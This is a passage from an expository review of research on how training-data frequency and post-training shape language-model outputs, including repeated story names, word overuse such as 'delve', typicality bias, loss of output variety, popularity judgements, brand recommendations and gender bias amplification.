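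Another model then extracted the characters' first names, their occupations and the settings. A statistical procedure picked out a core of 11 words, the most common among those that at least half of the models used. The core consists of the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one core word appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

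Hamilton and Mimno looked for the words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in the training data of OLMo 3, where a classifier separated fiction from other text. The table shows how often some core words appear per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
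| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, and 46 times as common as in the post-training stories. "Elara" is almost absent from novels, but it is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction. About three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of people's ChatGPT conversations, or from datasets derived from it. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned a tendency that older models already had.

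Even in the post-training data, few stories resemble the ones the model writes. Only 3,053 of 78,958, or 3.9%, contain a core word. The share is higher in the later, smaller datasets, rising from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, and these stories would push a model towards lighthouses only if the rejected answers contained fewer of them.

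### Rare overall, or rare after that prompt?

The 3.9% figure may be the wrong comparison for 88.3%, because it covers stories written for every kind of prompt. Many of them are fan fiction about characters from cartoons, video games and Japanese media. When a prompt asks for a story about a named cartoon character, there is no reason to invent Elias. The relevant figure is the share among stories whose prompts left the characters and setting open, but Hamilton and Mimno did not count those stories separately.

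If 5,000 of the stories answered such open requests and 2,500 of those contained a core word, the share after an open request would be 50%, even though it is below 4% overall. The real numbers are unknown, but Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories cluster among generic fiction. The share also varies a lot between datasets, from 2.6% in the WildChat-derived stories to 20.4% in a set of instructions that each impose several constraints. But no dataset they list exceeds 23%, so prompts would have to account for a large difference to close the gap.

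Hamilton and Mimno offer a different guess, which they did not test. Much of the post-training fiction includes copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content, which OLMo 3 seldom produces. If alignment training teaches models to avoid such material, they may default to the least offensive stories they have seen, such as those about lighthouse keepers.

Avoidance could contribute but is unlikely to be enough alone. For the 3,053 core stories to make up 88.3% of what remains, training would have to rule out all but about 400 of the other 75,905 stories. It is hard to believe that 99.5% of them are unsafe. Something must also favour the lighthouse over the many other harmless stories.

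Hamilton and Mimno also did not retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories, which would show whether the stories cause the habit. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) call the result an "end-to-end attribution" to the source documents, which goes further than the evidence. Their own study of ways to reduce the repetition used 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They found that Elara and Elias recur widely, though other frequent names vary by model and language. When they gave the models a list of banned names, the models began to overuse other names, more of them invented. A preference for "Elias" in particular therefore explains only part of the repetition.

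### Where "delve" came from

In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times in those from early 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for words with a similar increase in use. They discarded those whose increase had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more often than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing".

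Juzek and Ward measured ChatGPT's usage by having it summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. The generated abstracts matched the human ones in genre and subject, so the comparison is fairer than one between bare-prompt stories and fan fiction. ChatGPT still used the 21 words far more often.

Juzek and Ward listed six main explanations for ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve": the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the design of the network, the choice of algorithms, a learned link between these words and scientific writing, and human feedback. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward could test only some of these explanations, and only indirectly. These words were much rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which is evidence against the pretraining text as the source.

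Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of people in countries such as Nigeria who rate answers for AI companies. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of national varieties of English. But most of its samples contain only about a million words, too few to measure how often people use a word that may appear once or not at all.

They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and a chat model that had been fine-tuned and trained on human feedback. They measured the average uncertainty of each version's next-word predictions, where a lower number means that the text is more predictable to the model. The base model scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were distinctly more predictable to it. The two versions share a network design, so the design is unlikely to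 have caused the difference. But the measurement covers whole abstracts, so the chat model's lower score on ChatGPT's text may be due to features of ChatGPT's style other than words like "delve".

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, had both write the rest, and counted individual words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the tuned model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The percentage increase for "nuanced" is imprecise, since 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in the whole sample. The overall pattern is clearer, because the tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

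These results place the change in post-training, but they do not separate the effect of human feedback from that of the example dialogues the tuned Llama also learned from. Juzek and Ward did not have a version of the model from between those two stages.

### Do people prefer these words?

If human feedback causes the overuse, raters should prefer texts that contain the overused words. In 2024, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with the words and one without. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. Participants did dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI. The test was also biased against the words, because ChatGPT had to insert them whether or not they fitted.

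For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords. They then selected pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the words the tuned model favours and the other had few. They left out notorious words such as "delve". They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the model's preferred words.

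Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, with a very high significance score, but that score is for a test of whether the share differs from zero, not from the 0.5 expected by chance. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, which is too close to rule out chance by the usual standard.

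The preference also reversed when the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced". Only 46.6% of ratings favoured those abstracts, against 54.5% for the other word-heavy abstracts. Yet "nuanced" increased more than any other word between the base and tuned models. If raters caused that increase, either their tastes must have differed from those of these participants, or the participants must have since learned to distrust the word.

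### How a taste for the familiar could narrow the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general mechanism, which does not require raters to like any particular word. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, they will give slightly higher marks to answers that a base model already considers probable. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is then

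r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and α is the strength of the bias.

Training on human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is known to multiply each answer's base probability by exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

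π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When many answers are equally good, as with stories or jokes, the last factor is the same for all and cancels. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ, which exceeds 1 whenever the bias is positive. This has the same form as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers and training makes it permanent.

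Suppose that a base model starts 10% of its stories with one opening and divides the rest equally among eighteen others, at 5% each. With γ = 4, the calculation for the leading opening is

0.10⁴ / (0.10⁴ + 18 × 0.05⁴) ≈ 0.47

so it goes from 10% of the stories to about 47%, while each of the others falls to about 3%.

The leading opening can start from a much smaller share if its competitors are smaller still. An opening at 1%, with 990 others at 0.1% each, rises to about 91% at the same power. Typicality bias could therefore turn a rare story into the usual one, so it may explain Elias. But this requires the lighthouse opening to be the most common one before training. If it were one of the 5% openings in the first example, training would make it rarer.

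Hamilton and Mimno counted words in OLMo 3's training text but did not sample its base model to see which story it writes most often when simply asked for one. Ai2 has released the base model, so researchers could check this.

By the same formula, a slight preference among raters could have a large effect, even if it isn't obvious from reading the ratings. Under the usual model of paired choices, the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward measured, if real, corresponds to a reward difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the preferred kind of abstract becomes about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other kind, and with β at 0.05, nearly 7 times.

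*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias in raters using HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers. Each pair answers the same prompt, and raters had marked both answers as equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

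Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, though, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for clearer writing. These estimates also can't be used in the formula to calculate γ, because the test used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that answers varied much more when they asked a model for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this kind of prompt increased their measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The tuned models could evidently still produce alternatives that they rarely gave by default. This would be true whatever had caused the narrowing, so it isn't evidence for typicality bias in particular.

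### When the variety disappears

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies the narrowing where the right amount of variety is known. The researchers told a model to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A, and repeated the request 200 times. GPT-4o chose A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases, much as the story models replaced their banned names with new ones that they used repeatedly.

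Jang and colleagues scored each model by the total variation distance between its answers and the requested distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. A model that always answers A when asked for 70% A and 30% B scores 0.3.

They applied the test to successive versions of OLMo 2. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for fiction. They gave a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the beginnings of human stories and compared its continuations with the originals. The table shows their results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. Style variance measures how much the writing style differs between stories, and topic unevenness measures how much a story alternates between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one. The human stories have a style variance of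 1 and a topic unevenness of 0.105.

| Stage | Distance from requested distribution (Jang and colleagues) | Style variance relative to human stories (Li and colleagues) | Topic unevenness (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 6.03 | 0.096 |
| SFT | 0.321 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| RL | 0.442 | 0.52 | 0.081 |

All three measures worsen at SFT and again at DPO, while RL adds little. The style column shows the largest drop at SFT, but the base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers', so SFT was removing excess variety. Some of the drop may also come from the difference in prompts, since the base model received only the raw story and the later versions received an instruction in a chat format.

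Li and colleagues also measured how much the model's five continuations of each story beginning differed from one another, which is closer to the idea of a default. This variance fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO, so by this measure most of the narrowing came with preference training.

Narrowing can also happen without preference training. Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mistral 7B was much further from the requested distributions than its base version (0.45 against 0.20). Its developer describes only supervised fine-tuning, so a bias among raters choosing between answers cannot explain the difference. More training doesn't always cause narrowing, either. Qwen2.5-Coder was pretrained on trillions more tokens than the base model it started from and scored 0.17, slightly better than that base, while the instruction-tuned version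 of the same base scored 0.54.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. It can bring the output closer to the variety of the target text whether the model starts out more varied than that text, as some do, or less varied. The examples a developer chooses may therefore matter more than the method.

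Post-training also changes the kind of story a model tells. Li and colleagues compared model-written continuations of *New Yorker* stories with the human originals. About 20% of sentences expressed conflict in the originals, 47% in the base model's continuations and 7.5% after RL. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the originals, 13% of the base model's continuations and 45% after RL. The final model thus tends to avoid conflict, and this tendency is closer to a default evaluation than a preference for certain names is. Li and colleagues did not examine the training data closely enough to say which examples or rewards caused it.

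A model whose answers have lost variety may still have the underlying information. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the requested probabilities instead of making one choice at a time, its average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This was an easy test, because the prompt stated the target.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of many different people, and separately asked it to estimate how the public had answered. The distance from the real results was 0.46 for the role-played answers and 0.22 for the direct estimates. In a test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. A model can therefore give one opinion almost every time even when it can estimate fairly well how opinion is divided.

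### How much sameness comes from the prompt?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that the narrowing extends across companies. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the similarity between pairs. A score near 1 means two texts are almost alike. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

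For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the two answers in most of these pairs respond to different requests. A blurb for an invented religion will have little in common with an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the atmosphere, whoever writes them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also states that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline".

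Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.72 when they identified the pairs by grouping the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the ideas. Two answers with different ideas can therefore score almost as high as the averages that Jiang and colleagues reported between models, because they share a topic, a format and a chatbot's manner.

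Some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a decoding method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate among Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs, which was 32% by the first method and 20% by the second.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original project's answers, 90.2% compared time to a river, only 3.3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many other images. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. They therefore reject the description of two clusters, but they too found that one answer dominates. They also tested eleven other topics and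 found that answers about time were among the least varied, so time is a poor guide to open questions in general.

The river may be a very different case from the lighthouse. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so 80% of the time could be reproducing a human habit fairly accurately. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues counted time metaphors in a training corpus. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect them in a small pilot, but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

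## Names that appear together: facts, dates and judgements of popularity

Facts about named things are convenient for studying association because a researcher can count how often two names, such as "France" and "Paris", appear together in a corpus, then look inside a model trained on that corpus to see how it produces one from the other. Researchers have also compared such counts with less factual outputs, such as the verb tense a model uses for a given year, or which of two people it rates as more popular.

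### From countries to capitals in one step

At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input as a long list of numbers. Given "The capital of France is", it builds a representation of "France" in its middle layers, s. At the end of the sentence, its last layer produces another representation, o, which determines the next token. Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map gives nearly the same result:

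o ≈ W s + b

This approximation is a linear relational embedding (LRE). The relation has one matrix W and one list of numbers b for all countries, so the same map takes France to Paris and Poland to Warsaw.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated a map for each relation from eight examples. For each example they calculated how o responds to small changes in s, then averaged the results to get W. They tested the map by running it backwards to find, for instance, a change to the representation of "France" that should make the model answer "Warsaw". The map's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

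Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear map worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for under 30% of stars and their constellations. They suspected that frequency in the training text explained the difference.

### How often a pair has to appear

Merullo and colleagues studied two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion. For OLMo, they recreated the training batches in order and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed length of text that a model processes at once. Counting by document would have included pairs that never shared a sequence, because training splits long documents. Using the batches also let them total the co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints.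 For GPT-J, they had to count by document.

In OLMo, a relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59), as the association explanation requires. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

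The threshold held even at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, or 2% of the training run. In the most common relations, pairs had already appeared together often enough to reach it. A pair that appears 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens would appear nearly 50,000 times in 2 trillion at the same rate. Rarer relations reach the threshold later or never. How often a pair has appeared so far therefore seems to matter more than the model's general capability.

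This does not necessarily conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which models forgot passages that stopped appearing after the first quarter of training, because common pairs such as France and Paris keep appearing throughout. Merullo and colleagues did not test pairs that stopped appearing. They also make no causal claim, since that would require training models on data in which the frequency of the pairs had been changed.

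A model can also answer correctly without a linear map for the fact. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, although the map's score was only 44% and the pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42, possibly because people often express such relations without using both words. Framings are probably more like these relations than like capitals, since a journalist can present a strike as a nuisance without writing "nuisance".

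### A pairing of words or a fact?

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that a model can learn that two names go together without learning the fact that connects them. They invented countries, cities and facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on two kinds of text.

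The "Narrative" text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the "Referencing" text only implied it. For example, a "Referencing" passage might give colours to three cities, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. Andoria appears with all three cities equally often, so counting pairs doesn't reveal which one is the capital.

After training on the Narrative text, the models gave the right city a much higher probability than a random one. But that probability was about the same after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Models trained on the Referencing text distinguished the two. The table shows how accurately the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then answered several kinds of question.

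| Question type | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| From the animal back to the city | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| From the country to the capital's animal | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two kinds of learning also affected different parts of the network. Zhang, Li and Wu undid the fine-tuning changes layer by layer. After Narrative training, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the layers and retraining on the same text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3%.

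Models trained on the Referencing text may have had an unfair advantage on the last question type. To predict that Andoria's capital is green, a model has to identify the capital and then recall its colour, so training already gives it practice at combining two steps. This practice doesn't obviously explain the improvement on reversed questions. The experiments also tested only fine-tuning on a small set of facts, whereas pretraining presents a common fact in far more ways.

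Later work supports the idea that a model's existing representations affect what it can do with a fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that lower layers could identify the intermediate step in a two-step question, but upper layers failed to reason from it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) connects this kind of generalisation to linear maps, and its title is its main finding.

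If framings behave like these facts, a model that has learned only to pair a union's name with "disruption" would produce the word when a prompt names the union. It might do so even in a sentence denying any disruption, yet fail to apply the same judgement when a prompt describes the union without naming it. A test that uses only the name would then overstate how consistently the model applies that judgement. This is a prediction, because Zhang, Li and Wu did not test opinions.

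### The year implied by a verb

The association between years and verb tenses is easy to count. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", and the year at which the tense changes depends on when they are writing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening "In [year] there" and found the first year for which present and future verbs together were more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, that year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

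They then compared OLMo 2 with two counts from samples of its training text. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other included any year and verb tense that appeared in the same sentence. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, the first on a large web corpus and the second on a smaller curated one. The table shows the current year that each model and each count implied.

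| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' implied year changed with the data, and the smaller, later corpus was enough to shift it. This is consistent with Hubble, which suggests that text seen late in training can influence a model more than expected from its volume.

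Before post-training, the models' answers to a direct question about the year varied widely with its wording and did not consistently match the most frequent year in the corpus. After SFT, both OLMo 2 models answered 2023 every time, the most frequent year in the SFT data. When van Adrichem and colleagues added a constant to all the years in that data and repeated the fine-tuning, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount, but the year implied by the verbs moved only when the shift was fairly small.

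Instructions had a similarly uneven effect. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained to use a date in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave the requested year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt set the year to 2041, for example, the model gave the year as 2041 but used verbs as if it were 2024. Verbs matched more often in some other models, including Qwen3.5-27B, at 53.3%. Directly editing the network's parameters could change either the stated year or the year implied by the verbs, but no edit changed both.

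A default that a model learned from many ordinary sentences can therefore persist even when an instruction changes the model's explicit answer. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests one reason. It found that co-occurrence gives a model's representations a structure that survives large changes to the co-occurrence counts, because many words support it together.

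Frequency can also affect whether a model accepts a statement that contradicts a fact it has learned. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave older models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The Pythia models were more likely to answer with the correct capital anyway if the country was common in their training text. They were also less likely to repeat the false city if that city was common, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply more likely to output frequent names.

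### Judging what is popular

Judging popularity is a mild kind of evaluation, and researchers can compare a model's judgements with both training text and public behaviour. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made this comparison for two Ai2 models, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the models' pretraining, midtraining and long-document data, and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They randomly drew 5,000 names of each type and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, for a total of 2,000 names.

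Mozafari and colleagues asked the language model to judge popularity in two ways. In the direct method, it gave each name a score from 0 to 1,000. In the comparison method, it chose the more popular of two names and briefly justified the choice, and a statistical model turned millions of these choices into a ranking. The researchers used Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024 as an outside measure of popularity.

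The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the number of mentions in the training text, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Names | Wikipedia views | Direct, 7B | Direct, 32B | Comparison, 7B | Comparison, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Least mentioned half | 0.101 | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
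| Most mentioned half | 0.408 | 0.302 | 0.358 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The models' comparisons matched the training counts better than their direct scores did, and the larger model matched them better than the smaller one. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements align more closely with training exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. But the table gives only correlations with exposure, which show that the larger model's comparisons correlate with exposure more strongly than page views do. The conclusion would also require correlations between the models' judgements and page views.

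The values for all 2,000 names are also high in large part because of how the names were chosen. A judge that could tell the most mentioned half from the least mentioned half, but ordered the names within each half at random, would still score 0.75. The separate figures for each half are more informative. They show a moderate relation among well-known names and a weak one among obscure names.

### Fame or frequency?

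Well-known things are written about more, so a model could match the training counts just by judging popularity correctly. There is some evidence against this from the obscure names, where page views had almost no relation to mentions and so can't explain much of the 0.308 correlation between mentions and the larger model's comparisons. Other kinds of fame still could explain it. The model might also guess from a name's language, since an English-looking name is probably more common in a mostly English corpus.

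A cleaner test changes how often names occur while keeping their fame the same. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with small models of 163 million parameters, which had to choose the larger of two countries. In ordinary text, a country's area correlates with its number of mentions (0.62 on logarithmic scales), so the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable guess.

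Models trained on ordinary text guessed this way for part of their training. The habit became much weaker when Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned every country about equally often, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the artificial comparisons they had added to the training data. The uneven counts must therefore have caused much of the habit.

The habit was strongest very early in training. The models then began to favour whichever country came first or last in the question, and learned the right answer only if the data contained enough example comparisons. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through these phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared in every task. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models relied on co-occurrence at first and on more complex cues later.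 Even late in training, Chan and colleagues' small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

In finished models the remaining effect of popularity is fairly small. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They balanced the questions so that popularity was unrelated to the right answer, the order of the names, the names' association with words like "longest", and whether the model knew the relevant numbers. Accuracy was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the right answer was the more popular one. Association with such words had a smaller effect (1.05 to 1.15 times), and the order of the names had the largest. They measured popularity by page views, so their result concerns fame rather than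 how often the names appear in training data.

### Popular wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wrong option's popularity can lead a model to choose it over the correct answer. They wrote several multiple-choice versions of 12,210 questions, keeping the right answer and varying the popularity of the wrong ones, again measured by page views. In the hardest version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one.

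They report that models that could answer a question without options but failed it in this version chose a more popular option 99.8% of the time. The design nearly guarantees that figure, because every wrong option was more popular. The change in accuracy is better evidence. On one set of 874 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 41.0% to 42.0%. Stronger models from 2025 lost accuracy, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%.

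However, the wrong options differed in more than popularity. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question, which could hide any preference the smaller models had for popular options.

In another version, the right answer was "None of the above" and the other options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or an average of about 27% each. They therefore chose the popular name about 1.2 times as often as an average obscure one, a preference similar in size to the one Lehmann and colleagues found.

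### Naming a brand and recommending one

Product recommendations are closer to the evaluations that users ask for, and they follow fame much less regularly. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But this compares a familiar name with invented ones, so it provides little evidence of how models choose between two familiar brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) tested six models on real brands and found very limited evidence of popularity bias. The models often left out large, established brands.

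In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a running shoe brand, and the most common answer was Nike. When the models had to recommend a brand and then pick one, it was Brooks. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 of 42 product categories, usually changing from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand. Parikh did not count how often the brands appear in a training corpus, but market leaders are probably mentioned more often, so overall frequency is a poor explanation for the recommendations.

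Association explains part of the difference. The base version of Tulu 3, an open model from Ai2, continued a sentence recommending a good web browser with "Firefox" in 13 of 20 attempts, and a sentence about a well-known browser with "Chrome" in 10. Pretraining had apparently already linked Firefox to recommendations and Chrome to fame, as we would expect if the model follows what people write in each context.

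Preference training then strengthened the recommendation. In three sets of Ai2 models, DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points when both were on a list. The smallest OLMo 3 model's generated answers, however, changed mainly during RL.

The preference data contained almost no direct examples of these choices. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3 for requests for advice in the 26 categories, and found the recommended brand in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. He suspects that the models used to judge answers passed on more general preferences. In Tulu 3, whose preference data relied on ratings from GPT-4o, DPO moved the choice towards GPT-4o's favourite brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, so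 its favourites may differ slightly.

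## Gender and occupation: when output is more skewed than the corpus

If a user asks for a story about a plumber and gives no other details, the model will usually make the plumber a man or a woman. Researchers can count how often each happens and how often words for men and women appear near "plumber" in the training text, then compare the percentages to see whether the output matches the corpus's skew or exaggerates it. The result depends on the model, the stage of training and the counting method.

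### Measuring bias amplification

One common measure of bias amplification (output more skewed than the training data) takes women's share of the output for each occupation, subtracts their share in the corpus, and averages the differences over all N occupations:

amplification = (1/N) Σₒ (output shareₒ − corpus shareₒ)

Suppose that women make up 15% of the carpenters in a corpus and 6% of the carpenters in a model's stories, a difference of −9 percentage points. Men were already the majority in the corpus, so the model's output is more skewed than the corpus. In an occupation where women are the majority, the same difference can make the output more balanced, as when women's share falls from 70% to 61%.

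Averaging the differences across occupations can also hide amplification. If women's share of nurses rises from 80% in the corpus to 89% in the stories, and their share of carpenters falls by 9 points, the average difference is zero, although the model has exaggerated the skew in both occupations.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave an earlier definition that avoids this problem. For each activity or object, it measured the change in the share of whichever gender was the majority in the training data. By that measure, carpenters and nurses both score +9, so their average is also +9.

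### From photographs to text

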